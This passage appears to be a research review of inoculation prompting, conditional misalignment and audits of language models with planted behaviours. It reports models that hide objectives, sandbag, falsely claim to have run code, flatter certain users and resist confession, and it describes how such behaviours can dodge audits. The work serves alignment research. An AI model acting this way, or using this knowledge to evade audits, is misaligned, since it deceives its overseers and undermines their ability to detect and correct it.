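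This explanation implies that the instruction works only if it produces the behaviour, and several experiments support that. Tan and colleagues found that an instruction mentioning subtle errors in code protected against emergent misalignment, while a similarly worded one that mentioned only writing code did not. They also trained a Qwen model to answer in Spanish when told "You are Bob". In later training on capitalized Spanish, "You are Bob" suppressed the Spanish about as well as a direct instruction did. An equivalent test using "You are Alice" and capital letters worked less well.

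In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) measured the surprise directly in a Qwen model with 7 billion weights. On a set of "evil" answers, the average loss per token (the negative log of its probability) was 3.70 with no instruction, 3.36 with instructions to be evil and 3.83 with neutral ones. After training, neutral and random instructions left at least 95% of the evil behaviour in place, while instructions to be evil cut its score from about 92 to 32 out of 100.

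The most convincing test used a behaviour that the model couldn't produce on request. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, trained a model on French written in a letter-shifting cipher, hoping it would learn the French but not the cipher. An instruction to use the cipher should therefore give little protection, and it didn't stop the model from learning the cipher. The experimenters then replaced the instruction with a small set of added weights already trained on the cipher, which they attached during training and removed afterwards. This time the model learned French but didn't reliably learn the cipher. The temporary aid can therefore be something other than text, as long as it produces the behaviour.

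In a discussion of *Inoculation prompting: Instructing models to misbehave at train-time can improve run-time behavior*, a commenter who worked on a related project gives a slightly different account. In this view, the instruction makes the model behave *worse* than the training data, so training on the data should not make it worse still. Training might then improve a model that already behaves badly. Grant and colleagues found only a modest effect of this kind. Training with a single instruction lowered an existing evil score of 34.3 by an average of 8.7 points, 4.8 more than the same training without an instruction.

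### When the instruction suppresses too much

When training uses a fixed instruction, everything the model learns can come to depend on that instruction being present. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, call this conditionalization. They trained models with irrelevant sentences, such as a fact about Venus, in place of the inoculation instruction. In most of their seven setups, training with at least one of these sentences made some behaviour weaker when the sentence was absent. But in the Spanish and capitals setup, irrelevant sentences made the trained habits generalize better.

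Real inoculation instructions often suppressed wanted behaviour too. Replacing the single instruction with thousands of rewordings restored much of the wanted behaviour, but usually increased unwanted behaviour as well. Riché and Warncke trained each version only once, and conclude that conditionalization explains part, but not all, of the effect of inoculation.

Neutral instructions almost entirely failed in the experiments by Grant and colleagues, which seems to conflict with this. However, their main tests used the same system prompt as training. When they changed it, most of the evil behaviour that had remained after inoculation disappeared, and the behaviour also fell after training with several irrelevant aids. Both mechanisms therefore seem to operate, and the second matters more when the test is less like the training.

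Suppressing a behaviour may also not be enough, because a model that stops agreeing with a user's false claim still has to give the right answer. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* found that inoculated models rarely gave the right answer on a test with greatest common divisors.

### Bringing the behaviour back

Tan and colleagues noticed that inoculated models could still misbehave under some system prompts, including "You write secure code". Dubiński and colleagues studied this problem, which they call conditional misalignment. A model with this problem passes standard tests but misbehaves when a prompt resembles its training. They found it after inoculation and after two other treatments, mixing the bad data with harmless data and training on harmless data after the bad data.

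| Training | Misaligned answers, standard test | With a related cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% harmless recipes | 0% ("bored on a road trip") | 8.7% ("bored on a fishing trip") |
| GPT-4o: 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | below 0.4% | 22.3% (answer formatted as code) |
| GPT-4.1: insecure code requested for teaching | near 0% | 7.1% (question framed as teaching) |
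| GPT-4o: insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | near 0% | 0.41% (answer formatted as code) |

The last result is much weaker than the others. With eight questions, 100 answers to each and three training runs, 0.41% is only about ten misaligned answers out of 2,400.

In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. When asked its name in the format of those answers, the model said "Hitler" 31% of the time. They then trained ten models under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of the ten said "Hitler" at most 1% of the time without the instruction. With it, the rate was close to 100%, well above the rate without inoculation.

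Other prompts also brought the behaviour back, including "When roleplaying, be funny!" and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters". The results varied widely between runs. When asked to be funny, some models never gave the name and others gave it 90% of the time. With a second inoculation instruction, far fewer prompts brought the behaviour back, and all of them were worded much like the instruction.

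Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, inoculated Qwen2.5-7B against five kinds of bad advice, using the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The trained models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time when the prompt was restored. Because the prompt asks for malice outright, some of the 48.1% may not come from the training. The right baseline is the same model without this training, given the same prompt.

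Dubiński and colleagues ran a cleaner test with innocent prompts. They inoculated GPT-4.1 against insecure code with the same instruction, then gave it system prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The inoculated models gave misaligned answers under these prompts, but the untrained model and models trained on secure code did not, so the difference must come from the inoculated training.

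Two changes to the training data made the behaviour harder to bring back. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, then tested it with the inoculation instruction restored. When another model had written the training answers, 21.6% of GPT-4.1's responses were misaligned. When GPT-4.1 had written them itself, 11.6% were misaligned, and prompts with similar or opposite wording no longer had any effect. In DeepSeek-V3.1, 3.1% of responses were misaligned after training on answers that included the reasoning behind them, compared with 18.4% after training on answers generated without reasoning. Anthropic's models also trained on their own reasoning, which may be one reason inoculation worked well for them.

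A developer can also show the model what to do when the instruction is absent. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) took the 5% of training examples that contained only the wanted behaviour and repeated them until those examples made up a quarter of the training. Each repetition appeared under one of many ordinary prompts, while the remaining examples appeared under the inoculation instruction. This reduced the unwanted behaviour under unrelated prompts in all six setups, and on average it preserved more of the wanted behaviour. Repeating the same examples under the inoculation instruction helped less, so the change of context contributed to the improvement. The model could still misbehave if someone asked it to.

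### Predicting which prompts bring it back

Kwon and colleagues tested whether a model's hidden states could predict which prompts would bring the behaviour back. They recorded the state just before the model began its reply and compared it with the average state for the inoculated training examples. They also measured how similar each prompt's text was to the inoculation instruction. The table shows how well each measure ranked the prompts by how much of the behaviour they brought back, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance.

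| Behaviour and model | Hidden-state similarity | Text similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, 7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment, 14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capitals, 7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capitals, 14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

The comparison favours hidden states somewhat. Kwon and colleagues chose the layer with the highest correlation in each model, apparently using a separate set of prompts. That should limit the effect of luck, but text similarity had no comparable setting to tune. They also picked the test prompts by hand, and their choices were very likely to make text similarity perform badly. For capitals, the prompts included instructions not to capitalize, which resemble the inoculation instruction in wording, and instructions to write like an announcement, which do not.

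The result is also correlational, as the paper acknowledges. A hidden state recorded just before a reply may already reflect the kind of reply the model is about to give, so the similarity could be an early sign of the behaviour rather than its cause. An experimenter could test this by shifting the hidden state towards the training average under a harmless prompt and seeing whether the behaviour returned.

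### Creating a cue by editing the training data

The experiments so far can't show how an arbitrary phrase becomes a cue. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) deliberately turned one into a cue in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, and compare their work with Pavlov's. They started from the finding that Olmo-3-7B, a model not yet trained as an assistant, solved 42% of a set of maths problems normally and 78% when they began its answer with a full stop, two line breaks and "Okay". In one stage of its training data, 83% of the artificially generated examples of reasoning began with "Okay".

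Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout the data for that stage and repeated the training on a smaller scale. When they began answers with "Chicken", accuracy was 37.2%, compared with 2.4% after training on the unedited data. They similarly replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose", after which "Think duck duck goose" produced reasoning about as well as "Think step by step".

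After Wang and colleagues deleted "Okay" from the training data, the probability that the model would write it by itself fell from 0.15 to about 0.0000005. Yet when they supplied the word, the model still reasoned and got 38.3% of the problems right. "Okay" had already helped before this stage of training, and deleting it from the later data did not undo that. It lost its effect only when they gave it a new association by putting it at the start of questions. The model then responded to "Okay" by writing a new question, and accuracy fell to 0.2%.

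### Why skills often survive when inoculated behaviours do not

Keeping a skill file in the context during training resembles inoculation, since both add a cue that helps produce the behaviour and then remove it. But agents trained with a skill file often still use what they learned after the file is removed. To compare the two cases, we can take the effect of training with the cue as a share of the effect of training without it. In the six settings tested by Liu, He and colleagues, agents trained with the skill file kept between 29% and 91% of the improvement seen in agents trained without it. In one set of experiments by Grant and colleagues, training on sycophantic answers gave a sycophancy score of 94.1, while training under a single fixed instruction gave an average of 5.6, or at most 6% of the effect. These calculations and the comparison are this report's own, and the difference has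 several possible explanations.

**The cue may not fully produce the behaviour.** An instruction to capitalize produces the capitals by itself, so training has almost nothing left to teach. A skill file can tell an agent to open the microwave, but the agent still has to find the potato. Little is learned when a cue fully predicts the outcome, as with Terrace's full-strength colours, but the task can gain control of whatever the cue doesn't predict. The cipher experiment fits this well, because the instruction couldn't produce the behaviour and didn't stop the model from learning it.

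The skill experiments fit this explanation less well. With their smaller model, Liu, He and colleagues collected 1,213 successful runs from 1,920 household tasks and 497 from 1,920 shopping tasks. If the agent tried each task once, it succeeded 63% and 26% of the time with the skill in its context, so training on the successes could still teach it a good deal. More of the improvement survived for shopping (88%) than for household tasks (83%), as the explanation predicts. But the agent succeeded on only about 20% of the grid puzzles, and just 29% of the improvement survived there.

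**The household agent's test may be closer to its training.** Experimenters test a household agent on more household tasks, but they usually test an inoculated model on questions unlike its training data. The inoculated models that still wrote insecure code without their instruction, but showed little general malice, fit this pattern. However, their instruction asked for malice and not for insecure code, so the first explanation would predict the same result. Readers discussing *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* raise the same possibility, that a training cue restricts indirect effects more than the behaviour the data directly teach.

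**The cue may vary too much for the behaviour to become conditional on it.** Grant and colleagues found that choosing at random from three instructions left a sycophancy score of 41.1, compared with 5.6 for a single instruction. The varied skills in *AutoMaster* may have helped in the same way. But variety can't be the whole explanation, because much of the improvement also survived when Liu, He and colleagues used fixed skills.

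**The model may have a stronger habit to return to.** A chat assistant has been trained extensively in ordinary spelling and decent behaviour, while an agent that can't find the potato has no competing skill to use instead. This explanation is plausible, but none of these experiments tests it.

The contrast also has exceptions. For example, one version of the *SKILL0* agent came to depend on its skill files, but the standard version, which had practised without them, did not. Similarly, clean examples under ordinary prompts preserved the wanted behaviour in the experiments by Dymkiewicz and colleagues.

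The first two explanations seem the strongest, and one experiment could distinguish between them. It would train a model on capitalized maths answers under instructions that produce capitals 20%, 50% or 90% of the time, then test it without any instruction on both maths and unrelated questions. If the strength of the cue matters most, capitals should become rarer on both kinds of question as the training instruction gets stronger. If closeness matters most, capitals should persist on the maths questions in all three cases.

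### Generalization gradients and renewal

A pigeon trained to peck at one colour will usually also peck at similar colours, but less often the more those colours differ from the original. Behaviour analysts call this a generalization gradient. Kwon and colleagues don't make the comparison themselves, but their results look like such a gradient, since a prompt brought back more of the behaviour when it put the model in a state closer to its training.

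In the pigeon experiment, however, the experimenter knows in advance which colours are similar. With models, similarity in meaning is often a poor guide, because an instruction with the opposite meaning can work as a cue. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) trained models with an invented word in the inoculation instruction. Negating the instruction or replacing the word with English synonyms often still brought the behaviour back, though how strongly varied widely between training runs. Similarity measured from the models' hidden states ordered the cues better, but only after the experimenters had searched the layers for one that worked.

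In inoculation prompting, the model learns a behaviour with an instruction present and rarely shows it without the instruction. This is closer to a pigeon that pecks at red and has never pecked at green than to renewal, in which an extinguished behaviour returns in another setting, because nobody trains the inoculated behaviour away.

A closer match is a model that learns a bad behaviour, goes through corrective training in a different setting and then returns to the original setting. GPT-4o followed this sequence when it was trained on insecure code and then on harmless chat, but the behaviour returned in only 0.41% of answers. Dubiński and colleagues describe a much stronger case at Anthropic, where models that had learned to exploit their scoring received safety training on chats. The models then behaved well in chat tests, but up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained when they were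 tested as agents.

Even here, the parallel with renewal is incomplete. In a renewal experiment, the reward stops and the animal learns that responding no longer produces it. The safety training rewarded good answers to different requests, so it may never have taught the models that the old behaviour no longer earned a reward in agent tasks. To test for renewal, an experimenter would have to make the behaviour appear in chats first, train it away there, and then check whether it returned at a higher rate in agent tasks than in new chats.

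## Looking for an installed behaviour without knowing its cue

The experimenters in the earlier sections knew which cue they had withdrawn. An investigator who receives a finished model usually doesn't, and has to find out separately whether the model has the behaviour and how the model acquired it.

After full transfer, an investigator can easily find the behaviour without knowing its cue, since an assistant that answers everything in two sentences will do so for anyone. It is harder to tell how the behaviour was trained, because short answers look much the same whether a developer trained the model on answers written under a deleted instruction, used examples by human writers, or rewarded brevity. Some agents reveal their training by citing guidance that is no longer there, but developers can remove most of these citations without weakening the behaviour.

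After partial transfer or inoculation, ordinary tests may show nothing, so it can be hard to tell whether the behaviour is there at all. But prompts that bring the behaviour back often resemble the training instruction, so finding one may make the behaviour's origin easier to trace. This conclusion is the report's own inference.

### Logs and earlier prompts

A developer's records are the best evidence of where a behaviour came from. Suppose short answers first appear in the logs the week someone added "Answer briefly" to the system prompt, and continue after that instruction is deleted. The instruction is the obvious candidate, but a new version of the model may have arrived the same week. The investigator can check by running both versions on the same questions, with and without the instruction.

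An investigator with complete records can detect any of the four results of withdrawal by rerunning old conversations with and without the prompt, and with and without any text or notes that remain from it. The training records should also show whether anyone trained the model on replies written under the prompt.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that auditors who could only talk to a model detected nothing without knowing a key fact in advance, but checking the training data turned up suspicious examples.

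### Learning that leaves no failures in the log

An investigator who searches the training logs for a period when failures were frequent and then declined might not find one if the model learned the behaviour without errors. Terrace's errorless birds hardly ever pecked at green, so someone who saw only a record of their mistakes would probably think they had known the discrimination all along. The same could happen with a model if a strong prompt produced the behaviour from the first step and the developer withdrew the prompt slowly enough, though this is an inference from the work with birds.

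In an invented example, a developer shortens a prompt over 300 training steps, and the model succeeds about 90% of the time throughout. Without the prompt, it would have succeeded 20% of the time at the start and 90% at the end, but nobody tested that. The logged success rate would look the same if the model could do the task without the prompt from the start, or if it still depended on the last few words of the prompt.

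The model experiments described so far don't quite reach this point. The agent in *SKILL0* failed most of its tasks at first, even with skill files, so its logs would show a learning period. Supervised training can hide the learning period in another way, because developers often discard failed runs and train only on the successes. In either case, dated copies of the prompt and regular tests without it would supply the missing history. *SKILL0*'s repeated tests with and without skills provide this kind of record.

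### How many answers to test

An investigator without records can still send prompts to the model and count how often the behaviour appears. The inoculated models tested by Kwon and colleagues gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt. At that rate, the chance of seeing no misaligned answer in n independent samples is 0.988ⁿ, so a 95% chance of seeing at least one requires

n ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.988 ≈ 248.1

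or 249 answers. A hundred answers would miss the behaviour about 30% of the time.

One misaligned answer doesn't show that training had an effect, because a clean model may give one too. If a clean model gives misaligned answers 0.4% of the time, 249 of its answers have a 63% chance of including at least one. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 1.2% from 0.4% at the usual 5% significance level, an investigator needs about 1,900 answers from each model.

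These figures also assume that the behaviour is equally likely on every question. An inoculated behaviour may appear only under certain prompts. If a fraction f of the test prompts bring it back, the chance that m randomly chosen prompts include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − f)^m

If f, the share of prompts that contain the cue, is 1%, the investigator needs 299 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. If the behaviour appears in only a fifth of the answers to prompts containing the cue, a randomly chosen prompt has a 0.2% chance of revealing it, and the investigator needs 1,497 prompts.

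A larger sample doesn't help if none of the test prompts trigger the behaviour. Thousands of questions about road trips, for example, might never have revealed the problem in the model that Dubiński and colleagues trained partly on poisonous fish recipes. Varied prompts are therefore more useful than repeated ones when the investigator suspects a behaviour that is absent by default. If the model shows the behaviour whatever the prompt, asking a few questions many times may be enough.

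A clean baseline is just as important when investigators try to draw a hidden behaviour out of a model. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained five models to behave badly only when the system prompt implied that nobody would review their answers. One model, for example, stopped warning users about obvious dangers. Five control models had no such behaviour. They then tried ten techniques for drawing it out, such as writing the start of the model's answer, and collected 100 answers from each model for each technique. The behaviour appeared about as often in the controls as in the models that had learned it, so an investigator without controls could easily have taken those answers as proof that a model had learned the behaviour.

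### Comparing a model with an earlier version

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights. Comparing a model with a checkpoint from before the suspected training can reveal a behaviour stored in the weights, sometimes even one that no longer appears by default. It can't reveal the effect of leftover text, because such text doesn't change the weights.

The simplest comparison uses only the two models' outputs. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found that a language model could describe the differences between two models' outputs about as well as a method that examined the models' internal features.

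The probabilities behind the text contain more information. In *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026), the experimenters gave both models ordinary web text unrelated to the suspected behaviour. For each possible next token v after a piece of text x, they calculated

Δ(v, x) = score in the trained model − score in the base model

and then listed the tokens that most often had the largest increases. They tried this on a replica of a model that Marks and colleagues had built for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). The model had learned 52 false claims about what reward models (models that score answers during training) prefer, and had also learned to hide this. One claim was that they favour recipes containing chocolate, even when chocolate makes no sense. "Chocolate" was among the top tokens, and the list contained words related to at least a third of the 52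 biases.

Kocher and colleagues knew the biases when they read the list, which made the matches easier to see. An investigator who found "Hindi" on the list would have a topic to test, but would still have to discover that the model avoided English loanwords in Hindi. Even this method worked better with text close to the right cue. For example, Spanish text brought up words for colours, which matched a bias about Spanish answers.

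Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) ran the test closest to this report's subject in *Distill to Detect*. They gave a small Llama model the instruction "If asked what your favorite animal is, always answer owl." They then used context distillation on unrelated text to give a copy the same preference without the instruction. They gave another copy a preference for the soft drink Fanta in the same way. They chose versions that showed the preference when the topic came up but almost never mentioned it otherwise.

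An auditing agent called Petri then questioned the models. It was told to look for a preference, but not which one. It found the owl preference in 37% of sessions and the Fanta preference in 33%.

To make the preference easier to find, the experimenters trained a small block of internal values, placed where a prompt would go, to make the original model imitate the suspect. The block was too small to copy every difference between the two models, so it mainly copied the strongest consistent one. Petri then found the owl preference in 70% of sessions and the Fanta preference in 100%. A second auditing agent's success rate rose from 13% to 30% for owls and from 17% to 67% for Fanta.

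In this report's reading, the method builds a substitute for the deleted instruction. Talaei and colleagues attribute part of its success to this similarity, as both act from the start of the context. When they instead imitated the suspect by changing the original model's weights, Petri found the Fanta preference in at most 47% of sessions. The method may therefore have less advantage for behaviours that didn't come from a prompt.

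They also explain why an investigator shouldn't rely on a single positive session. If each session has a 33% chance of producing a correct report, ten sessions would include at least one correct report 98% of the time. But about six or seven of the ten would report something else or nothing, and the investigator wouldn't have the correct answer to check them against.

A comparison with the base model may also detect the training rather than the behaviour. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) planted behaviours that appeared only with a particular trigger. They also trained control models on the same prompts, triggers included, but with normal answers. One of their methods ranked the trigger as highly in the controls as in the planted models, so it had found what the models had learned to recognise. An investigator would still have to test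 whether the trigger produced the behaviour. Their best method for finding the behaviour itself compared weights. In 11 of 12 settings, its first ten results included a word that named the behaviour. Every method failed on some models.

### Seeing how quickly the behaviour comes back

A behaviour that no longer appears by default may still be easier to retrain than it was to train the first time. Psychologists have long tested human memory similarly, by measuring how much faster people relearn a list they seem to have forgotten. The comparison is this report's own.

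Kane and colleagues used this idea to tell apart the models that their ten techniques had failed to separate. They trained each model and its control on 450 blatant examples of the suspected behaviour, but updated only a small, random share of the trainable weights. When they updated 5% of those weights, every model that had the hidden behaviour came to show it more strongly than its control. They limited the share because updating all the weights teaches a model the behaviour whether or not it already had it. Updating too few teaches it nothing.

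The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had installed. An earlier search had found prompts that made the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code when it hadn't, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. After training with 5% of the trainable weights, false claims about running code reached 64% of the level that full training produced, while the other two behaviours stayed at zero.

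The investigator doesn't need to know the cue, but must guess the behaviour well enough to write examples of it. Some behaviours are easier to learn than others, so the comparison needs either a control model or several control behaviours. Kane and colleagues did not compare their method with others in a realistic audit. The method is promising for inoculated models because it tests for a weakened tendency directly instead of searching for the prompt that restores it.

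### Reading activations

An investigator with access to a model's internals can also examine its activations, including its hidden states. These can reveal a behaviour that the weights still carry but the model no longer shows by default, though only if the test prompts activate it at least slightly. Kwon and colleagues found that the similarity between hidden states predicted which prompts would bring back an inoculated behaviour, but they needed the inoculated training examples to measure it, and an investigator who doesn't know the cue won't have them.

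Sparse autoencoders, which split activations into features that people can label, can at least suggest a topic. In *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), one model had been trained to criticise AI regulation when specific laws came up. An auditing agent that could only chat with the model identified this habit in 1 of 16 attempts. With a sparse autoencoder, the agent noticed features related to AI governance, asked about policy and succeeded in 8 attempts. But it succeeded in 15 when it could write the opening words of many of the model's answers, which requires no access to activations.

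Investigators also need a baseline when they train a classifier on activations. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. A classifier used the model's activations from before it wrote a recipe to predict which of the five ingredients the model would avoid. It was 83.8% accurate, but always guessing the more common outcome for each ingredient was 77.4% accurate.

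### Asking the model

Asking a model what it has learned would be much simpler. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (Betley, Bao and colleagues, 2025), researchers trained GPT-4o on multiple-choice questions where the answer given was always the riskier option, such as a 50% chance of $100 rather than a certain $50. The training text never mentioned risk. Asked to describe its attitude to risk in one word, the model answered "bold", "aggressive" or "reckless" 97% of the time. A model trained on the safer options always answered "cautious", while GPT-4o without either training mostly gave answers such as "balanced" and "cautious".

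The risk-seeking model's description of itself may not have come entirely from self-knowledge, because it also tended to describe other people, such as a user's friend Lucy, as risk-seeking, though less strongly. When Betley and colleagues added training examples in which a few other people made ordinary choices, the model nearly stopped doing this, even for people who weren't in the examples, but it still described itself as risk-seeking. An investigator who asks a model to describe itself should therefore also ask it to describe other people.

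In the same work, models could sometimes report that their behaviour depended on a hidden trigger, but they couldn't give an example of the trigger. A self-report may therefore show that a model has learned a behaviour, and occasionally that the behaviour is conditional, without identifying the cue. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) reproduced such self-descriptions with a very small set of added weights, but found that the internal representations behind them differed between topics. A model that can describe its attitude to risk may therefore be unable to describe another trained habit.

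Agarwal's recipe model learned to avoid five ingredients but couldn't list them. Training raised the share of ingredient lists without any of the five from 4% to about 90%. When asked which ingredients a traditional chef would use but it would avoid, the untrained model named an average of 0.48 of the five. The trained models named 0.16 after supervised training and 0.07 after reinforcement learning. The untrained model had no such habit, so its 0.48 is a baseline for lucky answers. The trained models were also much less likely to mention the ingredients when describing what a professional chef would use, which suggests that training had suppressed the words themselves.

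The model did much better when asked which ingredients it would use. Its answers matched its later recipes 87.8% of the time, better than the classifier that read its activations. But listing ingredients is close to writing a recipe, so the question may have led the model to repeat the habit instead of describing it. Even so, an investigator may learn more by asking a model what it would do in a particular case than by asking for its rules.

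General questions are less promising, because *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models' descriptions of themselves are largely generic. Training models to predict their own behaviour improved the predictions but also changed the behaviour, so the better predictions would describe a slightly different model from the one the investigator set out to study.

### Experiments on introspection

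In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether models can report on their internal states. He recorded a model's activations on a prompt in capital letters and subtracted its activations on an ordinary prompt, which left a pattern representing capitals. He then added this pattern to the model's activations while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. In one case, the model immediately reported something related to loudness or shouting.

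Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named an injected concept about 20% of the time, at the best layer and strength, and never reported one in 100 trials without an injection. A positive report is therefore much more informative than a negative one. If an investigator initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a concept is present, a "no" lowers that only to 44%, while a "yes" raises it to at least 87%, even if the true false alarm rate is 3%, which is about the highest rate consistent with no false alarms in 100 trials.

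A model may correctly answer "yes" and still invent details. According to the paper, its experiments can verify the detection and the concept's name, but not the model's description of how the injection felt. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), two open models detected injections without false alarms in the control trials, but they often named the wrong concept.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found a more basic problem. In Lindsey's design, a model could succeed just by noticing something unusual. They added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept but nobody changed its activations. Four open models often reported an injection in these trials too, even when instructed to distinguish injections from the effects of the prompt. Such a report therefore doesn't prove that the model has inspected its own workings.

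Training also affects whether a model reports what it detects. In an experiment described in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), light training raised detection to as much as 95.5% and correct naming to 71.2%. *Latent Introspection* (2026) summarises another experiment, in which removing the internal patterns associated with refusing raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, but also raised false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. If a model reports nothing, that may therefore reflect how its developers trained it to talk about itself.

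In all these experiments, the experimenter makes a temporary change while the model is running. The experiments don't test whether a model can report a habit stored in its weights, let alone where the habit came from. They are a reason to distrust a model's explanations when it can't check them, such as a claim that it writes briefly because somebody once told it to.

### Blind audits of models with planted behaviours

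Blind audits test whether these methods work for auditors who don't know the answer. In 2025, Marks and colleagues had four teams investigate the model with the 52 biases, and three discovered its hidden objective of exploiting those biases. In a later, harder game, auditors had to decide which of five models were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on certain tests. Kocher and colleagues report that the auditors classified only one of the five correctly.

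Human teams can play such a game only once, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI agent. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations, in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the model not to admit to it, which gave 56 models. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right.

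| What the agent could use | Success |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus summaries of tests run by Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus activations changed to encourage honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus many answers with the opening words supplied | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus many user messages written by the model | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many continuations of plain text | 58.0% |

Tools with more access to the model didn't always work better. The three most successful tools needed only the model's text, and an auxiliary model prepared a wide range of inputs for each of them. Without those inputs, the same techniques worked no better than chat. Tools that used activations helped with some models, but their misleading output sometimes distracted the agent from tests that would have worked. For example, honesty steering led models to report faults they didn't have.

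How a model had learned its behaviour affected the agent's success more than most of the tools did. Half the models learned from documents that described the behaviour. The other half learned from conversations written by a model whose prompt told it to behave that way, and the agent audited them without that description in the prompt. The second method is close to training on prompted behaviour with the prompt deleted, and it produced the models that were hardest to audit. When these models also had the stronger training against confessing, the agent succeeded in 22.2% of attempts, averaged over all the tools, and no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The average was 51.3% for the easiest group, which learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. An ordinary developer who deletes a prompt has no reason to train the model against confessing, so these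 results may overstate the difficulty in everyday cases.

A tool that had the model write the user's side of conversations sometimes revealed the cue as well as the behaviour. One model had been trained to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and to behave normally with everyone else. Chatting with the model rarely revealed this, but when the agent used the tool, the imaginary users claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different laboratories, and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, depending on how the experimenters had planted it. The training had evidently left traces in the model of the situations in which the behaviour occurred.

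Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to make self-reports more reliable in *Introspection Adapters*. They trained hundreds of models to have known behaviours, mostly on answers written by a prompted model. They then trained one small set of added weights, the adapter, that made each of these models describe its own behaviour. With the adapter, the auditing agent succeeded on 59% of AuditBench attempts. The next best tool in their comparison reached 53%, but the published AuditBench figures include one at 58.0%, so the adapter's lead is uncertain.

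On the replica of the model built by Marks and colleagues, the adapter elicited reports of 16 of the 52 biases, compared with 2 without it. None of the model's answers mentioned the objective that connected them. The adapter also produced many false reports. Sandbagging was reported in 33.0% of answers from two models that did sandbag, and in 15.8% of answers from AuditBench models that didn't. Such a report roughly doubles the odds that a model is sandbagging, which justifies further tests but isn't enough to conclude that it is.

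Partial training may also help in audits. Kane and colleagues used it to distinguish seven smaller AuditBench models from their base model, training on examples related to the planted behaviour but not exactly matching it. They chose models that showed their behaviours clearly, so the method may work less well on the rest.

An audit's success rate on one set of planted behaviours is a poor guide to its success rate on another, partly because success depends on how readily the model states the behaviour. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an agent audited clinical models with planted biases about race, gender or age. It succeeded more often with models that stated their bias more readily (a correlation of 0.79), and it found race biases most often and age biases least often.

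Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often the agent would report one in a model that has none. The agent also gets credit for naming the behaviour even if it is wrong about the origin. A test of origin could use pairs of models that behave alike, one trained on answers from a prompted model with the prompt deleted and the other on similar answers by human writers. Auditors would have to say which was which, first from the models' answers alone and then with the earlier checkpoint and the training logs.
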